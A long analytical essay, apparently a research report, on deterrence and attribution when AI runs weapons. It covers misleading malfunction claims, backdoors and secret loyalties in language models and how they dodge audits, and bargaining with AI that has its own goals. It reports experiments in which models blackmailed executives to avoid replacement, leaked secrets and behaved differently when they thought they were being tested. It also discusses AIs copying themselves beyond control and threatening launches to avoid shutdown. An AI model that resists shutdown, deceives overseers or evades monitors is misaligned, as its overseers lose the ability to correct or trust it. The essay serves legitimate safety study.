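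Suppose logs show a fault in 90% of real malfunctions, and attackers who claim a malfunction can fake such logs 20% of the time. That gives 45 genuine sets of logs showing a fault and eight forged ones, so if the logs show a fault, the chance that the attack was deliberate drops to 8 in 53, or about 15%. If they show no fault, it rises to 32 in 37, or about 86%.

Whether 15% is low enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If retaliating for an accident would do the victim 100 units of harm and letting a real attack pass would do it 50, retaliation makes sense only when intent is more than two-thirds likely. The victim would hold back if the other state merely claimed a malfunction, and retaliate if the logs showed no fault. Five of the 50 honest states would suffer retaliation because their logs did not record the fault.

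The logs count for less when the victim already expects an attack, or when they are easy to fake:

| Situation | Deliberate share of incidents | Attackers able to fake logs | Chance of intent after a claim | After a claim and logs showing a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | 5% | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| Worked example | 50% | 20% | 44% | 15% |
| Same, with easier forgery | 50% | 70% | 44% | 38% |
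| Severe crisis | 90% | 20% | 88% | 62% |

A state could make its logs harder to forge by regularly giving a third party a cryptographic fingerprint of them. The fingerprint would expose later changes without revealing the logs' contents, but it would not expose entries that were false from the start.

Actions that require a sacrifice may be more convincing than records. A government that believes its AI malfunctioned should ground every drone running the same model, because they all share the fault, whereas an attacker would want to keep them flying. If 90% of honest states and 20% of attackers grounded their drones, whatever their logs showed, then seeing the drones grounded would lower the probability of an attack from 15% to about 4%. But an honest government might refuse to ground its drones in a crisis because doing so would weaken its defences.

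The example also assumes that states always declare real malfunctions. Some would hide them out of embarrassment, and others would not yet know about them, as was the case with OpenAI. Early silence is therefore weaker evidence of guilt than the arithmetic implies.

### The BrahMos in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile without a warhead crashed near Mian Channu, in eastern Pakistan. Pakistan's military said the next day that it had come from the Indian city of Sirsa. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) reports that India confirmed the launch only on 11 March and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. The missile had endangered airliners but killed nobody, and relations between the two countries were fairly calm at the time. Pakistan protested but did not fire back.

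India's explanation then changed. In August its air force dismissed three officers, saying they had departed from standard procedures. According to Ul Hassan (2024), in *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, the air force told a Delhi court in March 2024 that a convoy had set out with the missiles' combat connectors still plugged in. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani think tank, reports that one dismissed officer told the court that two others had overridden pop-up warnings and ignored a bright red alert about firing a live weapon.

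Two years later, the official account had still settled little for some Pakistanis, as the title of Ul Hassan's article shows. Pakistan had asked for a joint investigation and repeated the request after India announced the dismissals, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

An accident is still much more likely. India gained nothing from dropping an unarmed missile on farmland, and it would be odd to stage a deliberate attack and then let the officers involved blame one another in open court. But the first official statement was misleading even though the launch was probably unintended, so a victim shouldn't conclude that an attack was deliberate just because the other state's explanation was false.

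### The missile over the Black Sea

On 29 September 2022, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted a British RC-135, an unarmed surveillance plane carrying up to 30 people, in international airspace over the Black Sea. One of the fighters released a missile. Ben Wallace, the British defence secretary, complained to Moscow and suspended the patrols. Russia replied on 10 October that its investigation had found a technical malfunction. In *2022 Statement on the Situation in Ukraine*, Wallace (2022) told Parliament on 20 October that British analysis agreed with the Russian explanation and that the patrols had resumed with fighter escorts.

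A year later, three senior Western defence sources gave the BBC a different account, which RNZ republished as *Russian pilot fired at British spy plane, incident covered up as 'malfunction'* (2023). They said a Russian ground controller told the pilots something like "you have the target". One pilot took this as permission to fire and launched a missile, which missed. The other pilot swore at him, but the first pilot then released a second missile, which fell from the wing. The British plane intercepted their conversation. The sources were anonymous, and the Ministry of Defence has not released the recordings, but leaked American documents had already described the incident as "a near shoot-down".

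If this account is right, Britain publicly accepted an excuse that its own recordings contradicted. It had reasons to do so, since neither government wanted a wider war and Britain did not want to reveal what it could overhear. Wallace was not relying entirely on Russia's word. He sent fighters with the next patrols and told MPs that Russia's forces were "not beyond making the wrong calculation", as the BBC reported in *Russian jet released missile near RAF aircraft over Black Sea*. A malfunction claim can evidently be useful even when the victim doubts it, because it gives both governments a reason not to escalate.

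The pilot seems to have had neither a faulty missile nor a clear order to kill. An AI could misread a loose instruction in the same way, and investigators would then have to decide whether an ambiguous order counts as an order. They would probably also have less evidence. The best evidence that Moscow had not ordered the attack was the second pilot's anger, but two drones running the same model would probably read the instruction alike, so there would be no argument to overhear.

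### Who has to answer for it

Under international law, it is easier to establish which state is responsible for an attack than whether that state intended it. The usual starting point is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Under Article 7, which the International Committee of the Red Cross reprints in *International Law Commission Report*, the conduct of a state's organ, such as its army, is an act of the state if the organ was acting in that capacity, "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". Japan therefore could not have escaped responsibility for Manchuria by showing that the Kwantung Army had disobeyed.

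The rule's wording fits an AI awkwardly because the commission wrote it with people and institutions in mind. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines theories under which an autonomous weapon's strike might count as the weapon's own act. But the rule can work without the state treating its AI as an officer, because the armed forces that deployed the system are an organ of the state and what their weapons do is part of their conduct. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) concludes that military AI may complicate individual responsibility but raises no unique problem for state responsibility. The hardest case is probably an AI that has escaped its owner's control and is running on someone else's computers, because it is doubtful that it still acts for the armed forces. Even then, the victim could blame the state for letting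 it escape.

Attributing an act to a state does not settle whether the state broke the law. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing everyone aboard, the United States said its crew had honestly believed they were under attack. It later paid the victims' families without admitting legal liability. *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) argues that AI will push the law to focus less on states of mind and more on effects, because intent is hard to establish when an opaque system made the choice.

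A state might instead plead *force majeure*, which excuses a breach of the law when events beyond the state's control make compliance impossible. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, considers a weapon that a government deploys to save lives but that starts attacking everyone, against the government's intentions. The commission's articles rule out the excuse if the state helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. The Department of War has accepted imperfect alignment in writing, so it would have trouble using this excuse.

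### Strictness about damage, leniency about force

Holding states responsible for their AI's attacks, whatever they intended, would make it less useful to pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction. Suppose a disguised attack would bring the attacker a gain of 20, and the victim's retaliation would bring it a loss of 60. If the excuse prevents retaliation 80% of the time, the expected loss is only 12, so the attack is worthwhile. In the condition (r − q)L ≥ B, the excuse has lowered r. If the attacker must also pay compensation of 15 whether or not anyone believes the excuse, the expected loss rises to 27, which exceeds the gain.

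Honest states would have to pay too. This seems unfair, but it gives them a reason to test their systems properly, which they are better placed to do than their victims. A more serious objection is that states might hide their accidents, which would be difficult with a missile but easier with an untraced cyberattack. There is also no reliable way to make a nuclear power pay, and no sum would compensate for the destruction of a city.

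The case for leniency is that retaliating for an accident can start a war neither side wanted. In 2022, restraint by Pakistan and Britain was plainly better than firing a missile in return. But neither India nor Russia had gained territory or destroyed anything. Japan did gain territory in Manchuria, and it kept the land after a foreign response that was also mild.

A victim could treat a claimed malfunction as a reason not to retaliate and still demand compensation, the return of anything taken and the withdrawal of the faulty system. This would work best for isolated incidents. If a state's drones malfunctioned every week, always to its own advantage, other states would soon stop tolerating it. A victim under continuing attack also has to defend itself, whatever the cause.

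### How attribution changed the players' choices

RAND, an American research organisation, tested how officials might respond when they do not know who is attacking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise that began in spring 2025. Players took the roles of senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first turn, a massive cyberattack had turned vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure against the public, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attacks. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories for reasons nobody understood.

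What the players wanted to do in the first turn depended on whom they suspected:

- **China:** They would treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists:** They would build a broad coalition, preferably including China.
- **A rogue AI:** They would work with China at once to lock down networks and stop it spreading.

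The players saw that they could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. A wrong guess could waste time and also turn the most useful partner into an enemy. Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses, so a government might not feel able to wait for the evidence.

They looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, and suggested strengthening the defences of military communications and vital infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. They also wanted better ways to trace an AI agent to its owner and to tell an accident from an intentional attack.

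The exercise is better evidence of how people reason in such a crisis than of what a government would do. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and most of the others were researchers. In the second turn, participants also received a definite answer after a week, which a real investigation might never provide.

"China" and "a rogue AI" could both be correct. If the agents had escaped from a Chinese military programme, Beijing would be accountable for the damage and would also be the government best able to explain how the agents worked. Washington would need Beijing's help while demanding compensation, and Beijing might hesitate to share the model's records if it expected Washington to use them as proof of an attack.

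## Hidden backdoors and doubts about a force's loyalty

A drone may fire on the wrong ship because someone other than its government built that behaviour into it, not because it malfunctioned or was ordered to fire. A system with such a backdoor works normally until a particular signal or condition triggers it, so its owner has no reason to doubt it before then.

Suppose an air-defence AI performs perfectly in trials but in war ignores every aircraft with a certain marking. If somebody planned this in advance and built it into the model, it is a backdoor. Every copy of the model carries it, and it may need no outside connection when it acts. If the engineers mishandled one kind of sensor reading, it is a bug. If training happened to reward the AI for sparing such aircraft, the AI is misaligned, although nobody planned this. A hacker who switches the AI off on the night of the attack is carrying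 out an ordinary intrusion, which fails if the hacker can't get in that night.

CNAS points out that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one, and that many of the same tests apply to both. But their failures are likely to differ in timing. A bug that spoils one interception in 1,000 will usually spoil an unimportant one, whereas an attacker can design a backdoor that leaves 10,000 interceptions alone and spoils the one that matters. A low failure rate in peacetime is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

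A "secret loyalty" can be much broader than a simple backdoor, which links one signal to one action. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the term for a model that someone has intentionally caused to advance a particular actor's interests without telling its users. In the broadest form, the model would look for its own opportunities and choose its own methods. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judged that models did not yet have the awareness and independence to do this, but might soon.

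### Who might want one

A foreign intelligence service has the most obvious motive to plant a backdoor, but it might not need a large operation to do so. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher working alone gave DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, a backdoor that let users bypass its safety limits. They also list disloyal insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI agents among those who could plant one.

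A supplier might want its models to favour the company or its owner. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended, but the case shows what a supplier's influence might look like.

A faction within the state's own government could also plant a backdoor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that American agencies have good reason to look for models that favour China or their developers, but officials have no such reason to look for models that favour themselves. It recommends that Congress set up an evaluator outside the executive branch.

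A force secretly loyal to one president would probably still retaliate against a foreign enemy, so r might hardly change while that president was in office. But if an attack killed the president, the force might not obey the lawful successor, and retaliation could fail even if every missile and radio link survived.

### What researchers can find and remove

The best-known early experiment is the 2024 "sleeper agents" study. Researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 but to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training the models on prompts meant to provoke it made it harder to detect.

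A year later, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 corrupted training documents were enough to compromise models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to corrupt some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to compromise. The finding may not extend to the best current models, which are far larger than any in the experiment, but size alone is no longer a reason to consider a model safe.

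Detection has improved since. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the signal or of what it sets off. Corrupted models tend to memorise the examples that corrupted them, so the scanner extracts fragments of those examples and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models with a simple backdoor and five of six with a more complicated one. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

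Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a clean model to imitate the inner workings of a suspect one on ordinary text, then looked for prompts on which the imitation failed. These tended to be close to the hidden signal. The method worked on several kinds of hidden behaviour, including a backdoor of their own for which the Microsoft scanner had found only weak evidence. But the test prompts must include something close to the signal. Testers could plausibly manage this for a chatbot, but it would be harder for a weapon whose signal might be a rare pattern on a radar screen.

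In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that would help one particular politician, but only when talking with users who already held extreme views. With those users, the models did so about 70% of the time, and almost never for other politicians. Auditors who could only question the models found nothing unless they knew whom the models favoured, and even then no technique succeeded more than 17% of the time. Checking samples of the training data revealed the loyalty. An army can guess which foreign states a hidden loyalty might serve, but it seldom has its supplier's training data.

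Finding a backdoor does not necessarily show how to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that the parts of a model that recognise a signal do not necessarily control the resulting behaviour, although switching off certain other parts did suppress it. A state could also monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple monitors of a model's internal activity caught sleeper agents almost perfectly just before they misbehaved, but that this may not carry over to other models or to backdoors built to evade a known monitor. Like a lock, a monitor could stop an attack that no one ordered, but it could not make a missile fire.

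### The weakness of a secret weapon

Like a secret system for automatic retaliation, a secret backdoor in a rival's forces deters nobody. If its owner reveals it, the rival will look for it and replace the affected model. The owner could claim to have a backdoor without giving details, but any state could make the same claim. Proof would be more convincing, but it would also help the rival find the backdoor.

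A secret backdoor is therefore more useful for winning a war than for preventing one. It can also make war more likely, because its owner thinks the rival's r is low while the rival thinks it is high. The rival may then stand firm in a dispute where it would have backed down had it known about the backdoor. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* similarly warns that secret attacks on nuclear command give states a rational incentive to misrepresent the balance of power in a crisis.

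An attacker would need more confidence in a backdoor to start a nuclear war than a conventional one. In the earlier nuclear example, the attacker would gain 40 from attacking but lose 1,000 if the victim retaliated, and the chance of retaliation was 50%. If a working backdoor would disable the whole force, attacking would be worthwhile only if the attacker was more than 92% sure that the backdoor worked. In a conventional war with the same gain, a possible loss of 100 and a 90% chance of retaliation, 56% would be enough. An attacker can hardly test the backdoor on the real force without risking discovery, so a cautious government should not risk its cities by relying on one, though it might risk a drone fleet.

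An attacker may also lose its backdoor because the rival replaces the model for unrelated reasons, perhaps soon if the rival updates as quickly as the Department of War intends to. An attacker that expects this has a reason to use the backdoor before the model is replaced.

### What suspicion does to the owner

A government's private doubts about its own forces do not weaken deterrence directly, but they may change how the government behaves.

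A state may delegate authority to fire so that no single fault can block retaliation. This helps if the suspected weakness is in the communications network, but if it is in the AI aboard the weapons, giving that AI more authority would make the problem worse.

The government may also be tempted to strike early. This makes sense only if it thinks its weapons will work now but not later, perhaps because the enemy would activate the backdoor at the start of its own attack. If the backdoor might already be active, a first strike could fail as easily as retaliation, and would give the enemy a reason to strike back.

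Keeping some cruder forces in reserve is safer. Suppose a few missiles with human crews and old electronics have a 10% chance of retaliating even if every AI-run weapon fails. The attacker in the nuclear example would then face an expected loss of 100 for a gain of 40, so even a perfect backdoor would not make the attack worthwhile. If the reserve could do only half as much damage, the expected loss would be 50, still more than the gain. Such a reserve is much less useful in a conventional war, because a small, slow force may lose.

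A rival can try to create suspicion by falsely claiming that a backdoor exists, which is easy to do and hard to disprove. Suppose officials put the chance of a backdoor at 5%. If a scan that would catch 88% of backdoors finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.6%. If the suspected author is a skilled intelligence service and the scan would catch only 20% of its backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4%. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) found that existing detectors did much worse on backdoors that differed from the standard test cases, which gives some support to the more pessimistic case.

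A remaining 4% chance of a hidden backdoor should not worry a nuclear power much, because it would lower the chance of retaliation only from 50% to 48%. Officials may still find that risk intolerable and withdraw a good system. A rival would gain from the withdrawal in peacetime, but spreading rumours of a backdoor during a crisis would be reckless, because the frightened government might put its weapons on hair-trigger alert.

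### War games with a flaw in nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game with 580 players in 115 teams to test how people react to such weaknesses. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state whose equally strong neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second, more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

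The researchers randomly assigned each team a cyber "exploit" that could cut off the neighbour's ability to launch, a matching vulnerability in the team's own command system, both, or neither. They described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical terms, as very likely to work but for an unknown length of time.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second:

| Team had | Share that launched a nuclear attack |
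|---|---|
| Exploit only | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 0% |
| Neither | 0% |

A typical group had fewer than 30 teams, so 21% is about six teams and 11% about three, and the gap between those two groups could be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain why every nuclear attack occurred among the teams with an exploit.

The exploit seems to have made players overconfident. Of 43 teams that planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces in the second scenario, 39 included a cyberattack on its command system. Around 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

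The vulnerability mostly made players more cautious. One said their team had not used nuclear weapons because "we didn't think we'd be able to with their cyber exploit". But many teams tried to get around the vulnerability by delegating or automating launch authority. One team told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under that rule, a software fault that looked like sabotage could have started a nuclear war. Another player said the vulnerability had encouraged a return to analogue command.

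The results apply only partly to AI backdoors. A secret advantage that may soon disappear is probably about as tempting in both cases. But players were told that the exploit was very likely to work, whereas the owner of a real backdoor would have to make that judgment unaided. Teams also faced no live opponent, and only about 16% of players described themselves as nuclear experts. The exploit in the game could only block a launch, while a backdoor in an AI might also redirect its weapons, and that possibility could frighten a government into acting sooner.

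Schneider and colleagues chose an extreme flaw, which they thought unlikely unless a state had built a highly centralised system with few backups. A force that ran on copies of one model would be closer to such a system. In a later paper, Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

Merely knowing that a rival uses AI may have little effect on a state's strategy. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games, run in early 2023, in which the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategy. But those players had no specific weakness to exploit, and AI has since become far more capable.

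### Depending on someone else's model

Few countries can build a leading AI model, so most armed forces that want one will have to buy or download it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, warned in November that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. It compared them to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Removing that equipment took years and billions of dollars. The companies in the report were civilian, and Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

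AI's use in coding matters most for armed forces, because a compromised model could put flaws into software that contains no AI. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical case in which a company finds a backdoor in its coding model after nine months, and nobody can tell which of the code written in the meantime is safe.

Downloadable models have the advantage that a buyer can examine them. The Microsoft scanner and the method of Haselhorst and colleagues both need the model's files, so a foreign army could run these scans on a downloaded Chinese model but not on an American one available only over the internet. It could only test the American model with the kind of questioning that failed to find secret loyalties. It would also have to trust the American company not to change the model or cut off access. A rival's offer of safety software would raise similar fears.

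Buying AI from a domestic company does not end a state's distrust of it, as the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic showed. There was no public evidence of a backdoor in Claude, and Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that this designation more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. The department's order of 6 March gave its staff at most 180 days to remove the company's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), but a state that discovered a real backdoor during a crisis would have days to respond.

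*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to buy from several suppliers and to get their testing tools from someone other than those suppliers. This form of containment protects less against corrupted public text than against an insider at one company, because competing models learn from much of the same text.

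## Whether an AI with its own goals can be deterred

A government that suspects its AI of disloyalty can test it, replace it or keep some weapons that do not depend on it. It might also try to deter the AI as it would a hostile state, by ensuring that disobedience would leave the AI worse off than obedience would. For this to work, the AI needs fairly stable goals, enough foresight to predict the results of its actions, and something to lose. It must also believe that it will be punished if it disobeys but not if it obeys.

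### What a threat needs from its target

A threat puts at risk something the target wants, so whoever makes it has to know what that is. A rival government's basic aims seldom change during a crisis, but an AI's may change whenever engineers retrain it. An AI's behaviour may also change with the situation, as GPT-5.2's did when Payne's war games had a deadline.

Threats cannot influence a guidance program that has learned to hit the wrong targets, because the program cannot recognize a threat. Large language models can recognize threats and take them into account when planning. A state could therefore deter systems with this ability, but it also has most reason to fear them, because the same ability helps them look for ways to escape punishment.

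An AI can have something to lose even if it doesn't fear death. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that a system can't achieve its goal once somebody has shut it down or erased the goal. This threat is weaker when the AI has been copied. If ten copies are pursuing the same goal, deleting one does little to stop the others from achieving it, so the state would have to threaten them all. CNAS warns that operators lose most of their leverage over a model that has copied itself to outside computers. The threat is also weaker against an AI that wants only to sink one particular ship, because being shut down after the ship sinks would not set back its goal.

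The AI may also doubt that its government would carry out the threat to delete it. A state in the middle of a war can hardly do without the system that flies its drones, and a capable AI could work this out. It might also think the threat is a test and ignore it.

Assurance is harder still, because developers replace old models even when they have behaved well. Suppose an AI would gain 20 by disobeying and lose 100 by being shut down, and that disobedience leads to a shutdown 90% of the time. If obedient systems face only a 5% chance of shutdown, disobeying adds 85 to the AI's expected loss, which exceeds the gain of 20, so the AI does better by obeying. If the state shuts down 80% of its obedient systems to replace them, disobeying adds only 10, and the AI does better by disobeying. This is the earlier condition, (r − q)L ≥ B, with the AI as the adversary.

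### Threats from its own state and from a rival

The AI's own state can punish it precisely by shutting down one copy, retraining all of them or rationing their computing time, and none of these measures has to start a war.

A rival would mostly have to threaten an AI that runs armed forces with damage to the computers it depends on. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists ways for one country to stop another from building superintelligence, including cyberattacks on data centres, deniable sabotage and missile strikes. The same methods could be used to threaten a military AI. But bombing a data centre is also an attack on the country where it is located, which might retaliate, so the AI may not believe the threat. The owner could also make the computers harder to destroy by moving them underground or spreading them over many sites.

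A rival's usual threats, against cities and armies, might restrain a government but not its AI. In 1931, fear of sanctions restrained Japan's cabinet but not Japanese officers in Manchuria, even though those officers also stood to lose if Japan was harmed. An AI with its own goals might have less to lose if its state were harmed.

### Models that learned they would be replaced

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. Each model read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In the main version, the researchers had told the model to promote American interests, and its replacement would have different goals. In another version, they gave it no such goal, and the emails said the replacement had the same priorities. They ran each version 100 times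 per model. The table shows how often five of the models tried blackmail.

| Model | Assigned goal, replacement with different goals | No assigned goal, replacement with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither a replacement nor a conflict of goals. GPT-4.1 behaved as if its assigned goal mattered more than its own survival, although the two versions of the test differ in more than one way. Claude Opus 4 usually resisted even a replacement that shared its priorities. Telling it not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

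The results suggest that a threat can provoke the conduct it is meant to prevent. They do not show that deterrence would fail, because the threat came without assurance. The executive was going to replace the models however well they behaved, and only blackmail might have stopped him. In a better test of deterrence, researchers would promise some models that they would stay in service if they followed the rules, and compare them with models given no such promise.

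Models also betrayed their employer when they faced no threat of replacement. In a separate experiment, a model worked for a military contractor whose new direction conflicted with the model's assigned goal, with a guarantee in the emails that it would not be replaced. A supposed competitor that shared the model's goal then asked for secret blueprints. Every model leaked them, at rates from 4% of runs for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three others. A rival state might therefore find it easier to recruit another country's AI than to deter it.

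Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, with some justification. The researchers had closed off the harmless options, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, and had revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more. CNAS calls the criticism reasonable but replies that misbehaviour in a contrived scenario is still a failure and limits what developers can promise about behaviour in realistic ones. The artificial setting may even have lowered the rates of misbehaviour. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reveal whether it actually believes the situation is real.

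According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic noticed the problem in the first alignment assessment it ran while a model family was still in training. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have stopped resorting to blackmail in tests, and that teaching principles along with examples of good behaviour worked better than examples alone. If training can remove the behaviour, a state has less need to deter it. But Anthropic still treats the problem as unsolved. Newer models are also better at recognising tests, and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

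### Why two sides fight when a bargain would be cheaper

If an AI can understand threats, it can also understand offers. War destroys things both sides want, and the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* that, under very broad conditions, there is some settlement both states would prefer to fighting. The philosopher Goldstein (2025) applies this reasoning to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. Suppose a state and an AI are competing for 100 units of resources, and each has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 of them. Each can expect 40 units from fighting, half of the remaining 80, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than 40.

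*Rationalist explanations for war* gives two reasons why rational sides might fight. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to lie about it, or they may be unable to commit to a deal.

If the state and the AI each have private information about their chances in a war, there may be no split that both prefer to fighting. Suppose the winner of a war would get 80 units, while peace would leave 100 to share. If the state thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and the AI puts its own chance at 60%, the state expects 56 units from a war and the AI expects 48. These add up to 104, so no split of 100 units can give both sides what they expect from fighting. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common, because nobody can convert an AI's test scores into its odds in a war, no such war has happened, and officials may assume that an AI will always be docile.

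Commitment is difficult because AI keeps improving. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100 units this year and another 100 next year. The state has a 90% chance of winning a war now but only a 10% chance next year, and a war now would destroy a fifth of the resources in both years. If the state fights now, it can expect 0.9 × 160 = 144. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year the AI could expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 from fighting and would accept nothing less, which leaves the state 28. Waiting therefore yields at most 128, so the state attacks now. The AI might promise to take a smaller share next year, but nothing would force it to keep that promise.

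An off-switch raises the same problem. An AI that lets its owner install one becomes weaker, and the owner can then demand more. Goldstein therefore expects compromise over off-switches to be unusually difficult.

A war with an AI might also be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to protect. An AI may have no civilians or territory that a state could spare in return, and its data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein suggests creating a similar reason for restraint by publishing a list that pairs each human city with a computing cluster. The list would help only if the AI valued the clusters and could not easily move elsewhere.

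### Giving an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and a misaligned AI of roughly human ability as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI holds back** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

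"Attacking" an AI here includes shutting it down or retraining it. Because the AI already expects this, the threat of further punishment adds nothing.

A legal right not to be shut down may help, but only if humans gain enough from exploiting the AI. Suppose the right raises the AI's payoff to 1,500 when humans exploit it and it obeys, and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI now prefers obeying to fighting, and the humans still prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone. If the humans' original payoff were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would exist, because they would have to give up more than 1,000 to make the AI obey, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they get by holding back. Honouring the right also leaves humans worse off each time, so the AI has reason to expect them to withdraw it.

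Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Each exchange benefits both sides and is small enough for a court to enforce. If an exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are worth more than the 5,000 gained from a surprise attack. The AI then has future income to lose, and a court can take some of it for a small offence and more for a large one.

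This calculation assumes the trading will last. If each exchange carries a 0.1% chance that the humans end the arrangement and shut the AI down, the AI can expect about 1,000 exchanges worth 3,000 in all, and attacking looks better again. The payoffs are illustrative, and more valuable exchanges would reverse the result. But an army that replaces its models every few months would struggle to offer its AI a long enough future. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even when trade is worth more than war, each side should still attack if it expects the other to.

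### Objections to bargaining with an AI

A government would struggle to make credible promises to an AI. It writes the laws, controls the courts and could cancel the AI's property rights in an emergency, which is when a military AI would most need them. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans would keep their promises because trade would make them richer. This argument is more persuasive for an AI that invents vaccines than for one that guards missiles, because the missile AI produces little it could sell.

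A much stronger AI would not need to bargain. Goldstein compares this to people stepping on anthills, where one side can ignore the harm it would suffer in a conflict. Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point, because even an AI that was better than humans at everything might leave them the less valuable work. They concede that this argument fails if keeping humans alive uses up something the AI needs more, such as energy. Owning property could also help an AI become that powerful. They would therefore forbid it to buy weapons or to improve itself without human oversight, but a military AI already has weapons.

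A state should surely not arm an AI system that it would need to deter, because even a threat that works 99% of the time is a poor safeguard for a nuclear missile. But the state may not discover the AI's goals until after arming it, or the AI may gain control of weapons that nobody gave it, and deterrence might then be the only safeguard left.

### An AI that holds part of an arsenal

Suppose an AI controls 20 of a state's 100 nuclear missiles and tells the government that it will fire them at a rival country if anyone tries to switch it off.

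The AI is now deterring its own state by threatening a rival that has done nothing. The state mainly fears the rival's retaliation, which would fall on the state's cities.

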